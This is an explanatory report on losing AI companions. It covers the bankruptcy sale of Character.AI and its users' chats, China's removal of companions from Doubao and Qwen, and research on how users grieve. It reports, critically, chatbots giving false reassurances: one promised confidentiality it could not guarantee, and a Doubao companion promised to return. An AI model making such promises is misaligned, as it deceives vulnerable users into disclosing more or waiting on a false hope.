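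Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that it had struggled to become profitable, that its legal costs were high and that the litigation worried potential investors. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

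Character.AI told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running, that paid subscriptions continued, and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. It hoped to find a buyer who would keep the service going, but said that otherwise "the platform will be wound down". This was far less comforting than "always here", but it was true and users could still act on it.

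Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with court approval. The company picks an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. Others can then outbid it at an auction. A judge then hears objections and decides whether to approve the sale. Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims on them, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This generally means the old debts stay with the bankrupt company, which uses the money from the sale to pay what it can.

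On 14 November, Character.AI selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform, one day after the LLC was formed in Delaware. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash price is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The remaining $7 million or more may include debts that the buyer takes over. Disney won a separate bid of $20 million for a lasting, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. Disney does not get the app or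 the users' chats.

### What the buyer would get

The sale covers most of the layers that make up a companion:

| Part of the service | What happens in the sale | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, website and apps | Go to the buyer | Prices, features, advertising |
| AI models | Go to the buyer | The buyer could switch to a different or cheaper model |
| Servers and AI infrastructure | The buyer takes over 58 core contracts | Suppliers' prices and terms |
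| Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories | Go to the buyer | Who can read or use the chats, and which characters stay |
| Under-18s' accounts and data | Do not go to the buyer | These users lose the link between their account and the platform |

Users of GPT-4o could move their chats to another service, but they couldn't take the model. In the Character.AI sale, the models, characters and chat histories would all go to the same new owner. If the owner kept them together, an adult user might notice only a new company name in the terms of service.

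It is unclear whether the buyer could afford to do so. Character.AI said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the cash price equals about three months of losses. The buyer may escape most of the old legal claims, but it would still have to pay for computing. It could charge more, show more advertising, or run cheaper models, though a cheaper model might change how every character talks. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the opening deal already included Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks. Character.AI had tried to save money by making its product worse, Koebler writes, but this did not rescue it.

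The buyer also may not get many of the people who know how the platform works. The November contract required it to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

### What Character.AI told users about their chats

On 23 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection to the proposed terms. They said the company planned to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The 21 million figure appears to come from the company's own records, since the states had earlier cited a Kentucky complaint that used those records to count more than 21.6 million accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

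The states cited Character.AI's privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They argued that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data to a new owner without telling users, the states or the court. "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information," they wrote, and they singled out sensitive chats and chats from when users were minors.

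Character.AI argues that its privacy policy permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the transfer is meant to let current users "continue to access their accounts, characters and chat histories" without a break in service.

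Both sides may be quoting the policy correctly, because a company can promise not to sell personal information while reserving the right to transfer it with the whole business. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the policy allowed a transfer if the company was sold. But Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked the company to show what earlier versions had said and how it had told users about changes. If the company added the transfer permission only in July, people who had confided in its characters for years did so under different terms.

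According to the Trustee's office, when a user asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot also promised not to share them "without your explicit permission" and called itself "a safe, confidential space". The model could not control the company's database or who bought it. This promise may do more harm than Moxie's false assurance to its owner, because it could encourage someone to disclose things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Users who asked the chatbot about privacy were also more likely to read its answer than to read the privacy policy closely.

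### Keeping the companion and protecting the chats

Attached users most want the new owner to keep their chats, but these are also what they would least like a stranger to read. Suppose a woman has spent a year telling a "therapist" character about her eating disorder. If her chats aren't transferred, the character may still talk in the same way, but it won't have access to anything she told it. Transferring them would give a firm formed in November 2026 a detailed record of her illness.

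For adults who still use the platform, the company's argument is good. Leaving their chats out of the sale would take away the past they share with their characters, and a failed sale could take away the characters too. The states asked the court to reject these terms and this lead bidder and to require safeguards in any sale, but they did not ask it to shut the service down. They also said the chatbot service appeared to break their consumer protection laws, so meeting their demands might have changed the companions too.

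The argument doesn't cover everything in the sale, though. The data includes IP addresses and possibly other location data, and a character doesn't need old IP addresses to carry on a conversation. The risk scores are a harder case, because a new owner might use them to look out for someone in danger, but they would be among the most damaging things to leak.

Continuity also matters little to people who have stopped using the platform. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to the Trustee's filing. Even if all of them were American and had one account each, about 9 million of the 21 million US accounts would go unused in a typical month. This estimate is rough because the figures may come from different dates, but it suggests the company would hand over many people's chats without giving them anything they were likely to use.

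Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in to the sale of their data. The new owner could ask them when they next logged in, with a neutral party holding the old chats until they agreed. This would take active users a minute, and the neutral party could eventually delete the chats of people who never returned. A few would return too late, perhaps after a long illness, and find their companion's history gone. Users would also feel pressure to consent, since refusing might mean losing a companion they loved.

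Saubestre said at the end of October that a buyer would have to keep to the old privacy policy until users agreed to a change. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November appears weaker. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract depended on a court order allowing the transfer without asking users again, and that its privacy promises ended once the sale closed. The company's earlier template contract had left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

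Character.AI says the buyer "is committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards. But Character.AI will no longer run the platform, so users would need that commitment written into a contract or court order that binds the new owner.

They also need to know who the owner is. Character.AI had asked the court to let it keep the buyer's financial backer confidential. It then named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Giella reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a court-ordered privacy ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder's selection, though that doesn't necessarily mean they approved of the final terms.

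Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) compared bankruptcy to a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a remark reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. She has reason to worry, but the court can restrict or block a sale of user data, and the states argue that privacy laws still apply to a bankrupt company.

### What happens to teenagers' histories

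Character.AI's December announcement says no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs, an investment firm's new company. The excluded data would include the conversations of a 16-year-old who lost open-ended chat in 2025. The states had demanded that any sale leave out children's chats, so they seem to have got much of what they wanted on this point.

The same rule means the teenager can't expect to return at 18 and continue the old conversations. The character may still be available to adults, but the old account and its history will not carry over. The company did not say in its announcement whether it would delete those histories or keep them, or for how long. Anyone who wanted to save theirs would need to export them first, if the export tool worked for their account.

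The exclusion also has gaps. Someone who was 17 when the ban began may be 18 now. Under the company's wording, they no longer have an under-18 account, so the chats they wrote at 15 could pass to the buyer. The states' broader objection covered chats that users wrote as minors, whatever their age today. The exclusion could also miss children who gave a false birth date, unless the company's age checks had caught them. The number of accounts containing a child's conversations is therefore probably higher than 2.1 million.

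### The sale was not yet final

The court first scheduled the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, then moved it to 7 and 8 December. Some headlines had already described the platform as sold, but Judge Brendan Shannon still had to approve the deal. As of 6 December, the hearing had not yet taken place, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

The company expected to complete the sale on or about 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs didn't complete the purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, would be entitled to buy the platform. Until a sale closed, Character.AI still held the chats, and users who didn't want a new owner to have theirs could ask it to delete their accounts.

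## China, 2026: personal companions removed from general chatbots

In July 2026, just as new national rules on AI companthe services took effect, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, removed companions from Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, and the e-commerce company Alibaba removed them from Qwen. Users of every age lost their companions, whereas Character.AI had ended open-ended chat only for teenagers. In both Chinese apps, users had been able to turn the general assistant into an "agent", a character with a fixed name, personality and way of speaking. People made tutors, office helpers, boyfriends and copies of relatives who had died.

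The companies bear part of the responsibility for the loss, though press reports mostly blamed the new rules. The rules don't name any product, and they allow adults to have AI partners.

### What the Interim Measures require

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication and offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. A general chatbot can therefore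 be exempt while it drafts an email but covered when the same user tells it about a divorce.

Among other things, Article 8 bars providers from catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. The translation and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) both present these elements as required together. On that reading, a provider doesn't break the rule just because a user is fond of a companion. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a stricter rule, a ban on services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", under which either effect would be enough. A company's lawyers could not be sure which reading an official would apply.

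Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety throughout the life of a service, including upgrades and termination. They must set out what safety requires at each stage, and they must be able to warn users about over-dependence and protect their mental health. They may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. The article doesn't explain what a safe termination involves, but covering termination at all implies that ending a service can hurt people. Its mention of upgrades could cover changes like the one that upset Replika's users.

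Article 14 bans providers from offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must also take effective steps to identify minors and offer them a special mode with time limits and alerts for guardians. No article bans virtual partners for adults, and Article 6 encourages providers to expand in an orderly way into companionship for older people.

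Article 16 requires providers to give users a way to copy and delete their chat records. Article 20 requires a provider that stops a service to tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, to publish an announcement promptly. It sets no minimum notice period, so one day might be enough.

The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. But the authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop the service, which would worry a large company much more than the fines.

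### Three removals in about two weeks

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, acted first by removing the section for user-built agents from its chatbot Yuanbao.

| App | Announcement | Companions stop | Access to records ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Yuanbao | Date unclear | 30 June | Unclear |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 4 July | 10 July; other agents on 15 July | At shutdown, though one report gives 15 October |
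| ByteDance's Doubao | Night of 3 July | 15 July | 15 October |

The Yuanbao date comes from The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. The most detailed account of the other two apps' notices is Chen's *Are we human?* (2026), in the South China Morning Post. Other reports differ on the timing. TechNode dates both announcements to the Saturday, perhaps because Doubao's came so late on Friday. Lv's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (2026) gives 3 June, almost certainly a mistake for 3 July, since a user told Sixth Tone that she received Doubao's notice in early July. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) suggests that Alibaba's plan was known before ByteDance's.

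The disagreement about Qwen's records matters more, because a user who believed the wrong report could have lost them all on 10 July. TechNode reported that users of both apps could read their old conversations until 15 October. The South China Morning Post reported that only Doubao offered this, and that Qwen users would lose their settings and conversations at the shutdown. The Post's account is more convincing because it describes the two notices separately and gives Qwen its own dates, while TechNode may have merged them.

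Doubao's users had twelve days with their companions after the announcement, and Qwen's had six, slightly fewer than Soulmate's users had. ByteDance and Alibaba were in a far better position to plan than Soulmate's owner, because the government had published the rules and their starting date twelve weeks before Doubao's notice. A Doubao user in Tianjin surnamed Tang read about the rules in May and was "very worried and scared", she told Sixth Tone, but assumed that Doubao would be spared.

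Neither company clearly broke Article 20. The article set no minimum period, and it took effect only on 15 July, the day Doubao's companions stopped and five days after Qwen's did.

### Why the companies removed them

Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason. According to Lv, both companies also cited uncertainty about the rules, because regulators had not yet published specific compliance standards. Trivium China reports that Alibaba was taking its agents offline until it could work out how to comply.

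Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* calls the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" murky and says the rules leave much of the judgement to providers. In a Chinese law article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) also argue that the rules need to define more clearly which services they cover and whom they regulate. They propose adding examples to the general definition and setting different duties for companies that provide a companion directly and those that do so indirectly. A company like Alibaba might then know whether it was responsible for a companion character, such as a husband, that a user had written.

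But ByteDance kept companions running in Maoxiang, a separate app for chatting with AI characters that is subject to the same rules, and sent Doubao's users there. Xingye, a companion app from the AI company MiniMax, also continued. On 13 July, two days before the rules took effect, the Chinese games studio miHoYo released a new companion called Olivia Lin, a Shanghai piano student who answers letters, on the games platform Steam. It passed 100,000 downloads within a day, according to The Next Web.

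The most likely explanation is that ByteDance had more to lose with Doubao. If officials found a problem with Maoxiang's companions, they might suspend an app with about 4 million monthly users, whereas a similar problem in Doubao could threaten a general assistant with 382 million. Lv cites analysts who expect other companies to move risky companion features into separate apps for similar reasons. The internet commentator Liu Dingding told Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, that the companies might also want to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

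Officials may have pressed the companies in private. Article 29 lets them summon a provider's senior managers over safety risks, and a company might act before being summoned. But nobody has reported such a meeting or an order to remove the companions. Based on what is known, the companies chose to withdraw them under pressure from rules that were hard to interpret.

A separate app doesn't automatically protect children better. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers, according to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security. But Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, says only that the app "may" require users to verify their age. Children can also get around the checks by registering with an adult's phone or identity number. Dedicated apps can close too, as NetEase Cloud Music's Miaoshi did on 14 July.

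### What users lost

A postgraduate in Kunming surnamed Li had spent two years talking to Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that he had pulled her out of "the spiral of self-doubt". On their last day, they revisited shared memories, such as watching fireworks, and she told him, "No matter what, I will find you again." Li accepted that ByteDance had business and legal reasons to act, but felt that the blunt shutdown ignored what users had invested.

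In other cases the companion promised to return. *The Grief Nobody Counted* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, retells an interview by the news site Rest of World with Bagel Su, a 21-year-old student who cried every day in the week before the shutdown. Her Doubao boyfriend told her that he wanted her to move on, but also that he would find a way to come back, which the model had no means of doing. Hearing that he wanted her to move on may have helped her, but the promise to return could keep her waiting.

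Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend and said she never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she told the Associated Press (*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, ABC News, 2026). A woman in Tianjin posted a memorial to her "AI husband" of two years, who used to tell her she had worked hard that day. She wrote that he wasn't real but that "a string of code has given me the greatest emotional support" (*China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like*, 2026).

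Some users felt the loss less sharply. A user in Hebei province surnamed Wang, who had few friends at school, missed her agent's late-night advice and said her life had gradually become boring. Tang used her agents to develop stories about characters she had invented, so she lost a writing partner more than a companion.

Nobody has published how many people lost a companion. Just Security writes of "millions of users", which is plausible, but neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has released a figure. The closest figure is from 2024, when ByteDance said users had built more than 8 million agents in Doubao, which then had 26 million monthly users. One person could build several agents, and many agents were never companions. Doubao has since grown nearly fifteenfold, to 382 million monthly users, but they certainly did not all lose a companion, and there is no reason to think the newer users built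 companions at the same rate.

### Trying to move to Maoxiang

Doubao users who moved to Maoxiang, as ByteDance suggested, had to build their characters again, although Sixth Tone describes the three months until 15 October as a grace period for migrating them. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), a Chinese article by ifanr about the end of AI companion services, reports that the two apps' servers are not connected and that ByteDance offered no way to move a character together with its memories.

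Users could carry over a name, a picture and a description, and feed in some of the old conversations. But according to ifanr, they found that the voice, way of speaking and memory were different, and complained that the familiar persona had collapsed. Tang quickly gave up on Maoxiang because of the advertisements and because its characters were "easily pulled out of character". Li set up similar agents on other platforms and looked for traces of Scaramouche in each new conversation, but was always disappointed. She had saved daily screenshots, and she used text-to-speech software to preserve his voice.

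These failures are harder to explain than those of Soulmate's users, who had to move to another company. ByteDance owned both apps and could in principle have copied the persona settings and memories across, and perhaps run the same model with the same voice. Article 16 restricts giving users' conversations to third parties but makes an exception where the user clearly agrees, so ByteDance could have asked for permission. The company has not explained the failures. It may have judged the work too expensive for an app that users were free to ignore, or been wary of moving a two-year romance to a service where regulators would be looking for dependence.

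### A right to copy, without a way to move

Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to offer an option to copy interaction data, including chat records. Latham & Watkins read it the same way, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* classifies the Measures as creating a user right. The Next Web's article concludes that users who want their transcripts "cannot have them" and that the Measures "give users no right to take their data out with them". The second claim is wrong as worded.

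The second claim is too strong for Doubao, because ByteDance recommended taking screenshots or exporting text, so users could save their chats, though slowly. One woman told Sixth Tone that she had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with her agent. If ten messages fit on a screen, she would need more than 3,500 screenshots. A user on Weibo, a Chinese social network, complained that there was no easy way to export chat histories (The Next Web, *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite*, 2026). It is unclear whether these methods satisfy Article 16, which doesn't require a single file or any particular format.

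For Qwen's users, the claim may have been true in practice. If they lost their conversations on 10 July, that was five days before Article 16 took effect. Alibaba might still have had to provide copies of any records it kept after that date, but the article doesn't specify whether users still have this right after a feature is removed.

Even a generous reading of Article 16 would give a user only the records, not the companion's hidden instructions or the model that produced its manner. It is unclear whether "interaction data" includes the description a user wrote when creating the character. The Next Web was right that neither company offered a way to move a character's accumulated memory into another product, and giving every user a perfect transcript would not have changed that.

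### Whether ending dependence justified the loss

The strongest argument for the removals is that these companions were making some people's lives worse. Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that a companion always says what the user wants to hear. He thinks users may then find it harder to accept that other people don't, and end up lonelier.

Keeping the agent running for another six months could well have hurt the woman with 35,000 messages, however much she wanted it. She had modelled it on an ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, so that she could say things she had bottled up. By her own account, the chats became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past. She came to value the agent more than her memories of the real man.

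But removing the agent did not end her dependence. She grieved, joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried Maoxiang, and paid for another copy of her ex on a third platform. She said she would gladly pay if Doubao brought the feature back. Other users also looked for replacements, and Just Security warns that they may settle on smaller apps that are slower to comply with the rules. If so, the most dependent users will end up with companions run by companies that regulators don't watch closely.

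The people who suffer most from an abrupt ending are probably the ones the rules are meant to protect, since someone who barely used a companion loses little. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should offer users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. The rules lend her some support. Article 10 extends the duty of safety to termination, and Article 13 requires providers to respond when they notice a user in extreme distress, which is harder after they have removed the character the user confided in. Users could still talk to Doubao's ordinary assistant, but a woman who blames Doubao for the loss of her AI boyfriend may not want to, and some users uninstalled the apps in protest.

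Research on attachment leaves it largely unclear how harmful these companions were. The Next Web describes a survey of 612 mainland Chinese users of companion apps in which those who were more attached were less lonely and had greater well-being. ifanr describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those who used it intensively for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they had small social networks. Both findings are correlations, so lonely people may just use companions differently from others. Nobody seems to have measured how Doubao's or Qwen's users fared after the shutdown.

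Some users suspect a different motive, that the government wants young women to have children instead of AI boyfriends. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press this but offered no evidence. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, gave the AP a simpler explanation. She said China tends to regulate early to prevent problems, and officials had seen reports of suicides among young Americans who used AI companions.

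The argument that removing companions protects children is convincing. The rules ban virtual partners for minors, Doubao could not be sure which of its users were minors, and some parents were relieved when the companions were removed. Users suggested checking everyone's real name instead, which would have kept companions available to adults, but a child could pass that check with a parent's identity number.

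For adults, the argument supports reminders, limits and help for people who are struggling. It doesn't justify giving users six or twelve days to end a two-year relationship, particularly when the rules still allowed adults to have such relationships afterwards. Even if the companies needed until July to decide, they could have warned users in April that the companions might be removed.

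## What the research on loss shows, and whether the loss or the attachment is the harm

Most research on losing an AI companion covers one service, and often one event. Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for patterns across several services. On 7 January 2026 they collected posts from five Reddit communities: one for Character.AI users, one for Replika users, one about chatbots in general, and two for people in relationships with an AI. They removed deleted and empty posts, which left 307,717 of 830,448.

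Two of the researchers read the same 500 random posts and marked those about discontinuation, including cases where users deleted the app themselves. They agreed on 97.2% of the posts and settled on 50, or 10%, as about discontinuation.

The remaining posts were too many to read by hand, and keyword searches missed people who described a changed personality without writing "goodbye". So the researchers used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to find candidate posts. On the 500 test posts, it found 41 of the 50 relevant ones and wrongly flagged 27 others.

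The model flagged 86,551 of the collection's 307,717 posts, and the paper's introduction cites over 80,000 posts "discussing endings with AI companions". That is probably far too many, since a tenth of the collection is about 31,000 posts. The model also flagged 28% of the collection but only 14% of the test posts, a gap too wide to be chance if the test posts were a random sample. These post counts don't measure how many people lost a companion, because one person can post many times.

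The findings come from about 800 posts that the researchers read closely. They coded the first 200 line by line, then kept adding posts, deliberately looking for exceptions, until two rounds in a row added nothing new. This approach, called grounded theory, builds its categories from the posts. It is good for identifying the kinds of reaction people have, but it can't measure how common each kind is.

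### Blame, finality and choice

The same update could feel like a temporary nuisance to one user and a death to another. Their reactions seemed to depend largely on what they blamed for the change.

| What the user blames | How the user sees the companion | What the user tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company or its filters | Intact but trapped | Try to rescue it |
| The companion itself | Changed into someone else, or gone by its own choice | Look back on the relationship and accept the loss |
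| The model, seen as the same thing as the companion | Gone with the old model | Accept the loss |
| Nobody, because the user ended it | Left behind on purpose | Move on, with fewer attempts at repair |

Users who thought the change was reversible kept trying to reverse it. One described pasting archived conversations into new systems, watching the companion fail again, and starting over: "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who spoke of "death" had not necessarily given up hope, since some were planning a "reincarnation" on another service.

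People's reactions also varied with how human the companion seemed to them. Those who named it and called it "he" or "she" tended to write about heartbreak, while those who called it "it" tended to complain about a faulty service. The second group rarely described a loss as permanent, presumably because a tool can be replaced.

Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily. One said a companion had helped them realise they were transgender, and left because they didn't want to waste their life "hiding in a digital space". But a married father who deleted a roleplay app because he was thinking about it constantly wrote afterwards that he felt empty and broken.

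The paper's claim that these beliefs "systematically determine" how people respond goes beyond what forum posts can show. People who are ready to leave are more likely both to leave by choice and to recover quickly, and those who have already recovered have little reason to post. The paper's summary table also lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response in all seven patterns, including the two in which the user ended things, which fits badly with the claim that those users moved on more easily. People plausibly cope better with endings they choose, but this still needs testing.

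### Four design principles that nobody has tested

From these findings and from the psychology of grief, Poonsiriwong and colleagues derive four principles for companion apps:

- Design for closure instead of ambiguous loss, with endings that are clear and that users can start themselves.
- Design for restoration instead of rumination. This draws on Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model, in which people recover by moving back and forth between facing a loss and getting on with life.
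- Design for practice instead of artificial intimacy, by labelling role-play clearly and using it to rehearse real conversations.
- Design for relatedness instead of dependency, by steering users towards other people.

The researchers drew sample screens in which the companion appears as a cloud, because everyone knows clouds don't last. On one screen it proposes to end the relationship, which it describes as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end". On another the user writes a message to a friend.

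The researchers acknowledge that they have not evaluated any of this with users. The screen where the companion proposes the ending looks risky, because users in their study who believed a companion had decided to leave described it as a breakup, and a kind farewell might feel like one too. The principles also assume that the user has other people to turn to, but some users had told a companion things about their sexuality or mental health that they felt unable to tell anyone offline.

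Not everyone agrees that companions should have endings built in. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a conceptual paper on AI tools for mental health, prefer some form of continued access over even the best-planned ending.

### Andrea and Xander

Hollis, a doctoral researcher in psychology at Queen's University Belfast, studied a single loss in depth. She recruited Andrea from the Replika forum on Reddit in May 2025 and corresponded with her until October. Andrea, who is autistic, described her companion Xander as her first real friendship "in decades". With him, she could write instead of speaking, and during a sensory meltdown she could feel that someone was with her without the overload of being touched.

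Then an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memories and relationship status. A later reset left Andrea with only his name. She refused to delete him and kept paying for her subscriptions while trying to get the money back. She tried prompts that other users recommended, and then ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion app Nomi, but said she could not "connect the same way with another AI again".

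One woman told Hollis, "I try not to cry in front of my husband." Even her therapist, a grief specialist, recognised the loss only some of the time. Hollis calls this "digitally disenfranchised grief", which is mourning made worse because other people don't take the relationship seriously and the company's decisions are opaque.

A single case can show that something happens and can disprove a generalisation. Andrea had a husband, a career and a therapist, so it isn't true that only people with nobody else grieve for a companion. Her story also raises questions for larger studies, such as whether people who keep an altered companion recover more slowly than people who delete it. It can't show how many users react as she did, or how much of her distress came from the update and how much from her existing burnout. Hollis acknowledges that she relied on Andrea's own account and could verify little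 of it.

### Experiments and follow-up studies

The better-controlled studies examine attachment more than loss. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned people to the different versions.

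At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye. Some of that may have been politeness, but people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once.

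Kirk and colleagues also used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had neither helped nor harmed people measurably compared with the colder ones. The participants were ordinary adults who were assigned a chatbot, so the result may not hold for someone who has chosen a companion and kept it for two years. They also answered the questionnaires at the end of the month, so the study can't show whether the sadness of the last week lasted.

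Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up heavier use had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people. The effect was tiny, though. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would, through continued use, end up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbots displaced friends or whether people with fewer friends kept using chatbots.

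By the second survey, 108 participants had stopped using their companions, and the main analysis counted their use as zero. Comparing their wellbeing before and after they stopped would have been more informative, especially if the comparison separated those who chose to leave from those who lost a companion to a change in the app.

However, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues, who also found that people's mood was better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot. Companions may relieve loneliness in the short term without improving people's lives over the longer term.

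Results from one service may not carry over to another. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about Replika's removal of erotic roleplay with those about OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered people, but Replika's users expressed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health, and wrote more often that their companion was completely gone. On both services, people who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

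The available studies are also skewed toward certain apps and users. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found that Replika dominated the 14 studies in their review, and about 84% of the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues' model flagged came from the Character.AI forum. Most of this work relies on adults who write in public, usually in English.

### What nobody has measured

No one knows how common serious distress is. In one survey covered by Alcívar Ponce and colleagues, about 50% of people who used social chatbots reported missing the chatbot after several days, compared with 35% of the whole sample. Missing a chatbot is much milder than being unable to work or sleep. To estimate how many people become that distressed, researchers would need a representative group of users who had all been through the same change, including those who weren't bothered by it.

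No one knows how long the distress lasts, either. The Reddit studies mostly stop within weeks or months of an event, and they follow forums rather than individuals. Someone who stops posting may have recovered, found a new companion or got worse.

Comparisons with other losses are weak for a different reason. Poonsiriwong and colleagues write of users "reporting grief comparable to human loss", but they compared the words people used, and a person who writes "my wife died" about a chatbot may or may not feel what a widower feels. Grief researchers have better tools, including questions that check for prolonged grief disorder, a psychiatric condition in which intense longing or preoccupation persists for months and disrupts daily life. In *No pets allowed*, Hyland (2026) used such questions to ask 975 British adults about their most distressing bereavement. The official definitions require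 the death of a person, so a doctor can't diagnose the disorder after the loss of a pet or a companion app, but Hyland put the same questions to people grieving for pets.

Of those whose worst loss was a pet, 7.5% met the other criteria, compared with 21.3% of those whose worst loss was a child. The pet figure is unreliable because only about 80 people named a pet, and only about six of them met the criteria. But the method would work for AI companions too. *Do We Need to "Be There" to Say Goodbye?* (2026) has already adapted a pet bereavement questionnaire for people saying goodbye to a virtual pet. Nobody seems to have used such a measure on people who lost a companion in any of the six sets of cases.

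*Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports that about 9.8% of people bereaved by a natural death develop prolonged grief disorder. Even if losing an AI companion were as hard as losing a person, most users would probably recover without developing the disorder. But with hundreds of thousands of users, a small percentage could still be a lot of people.

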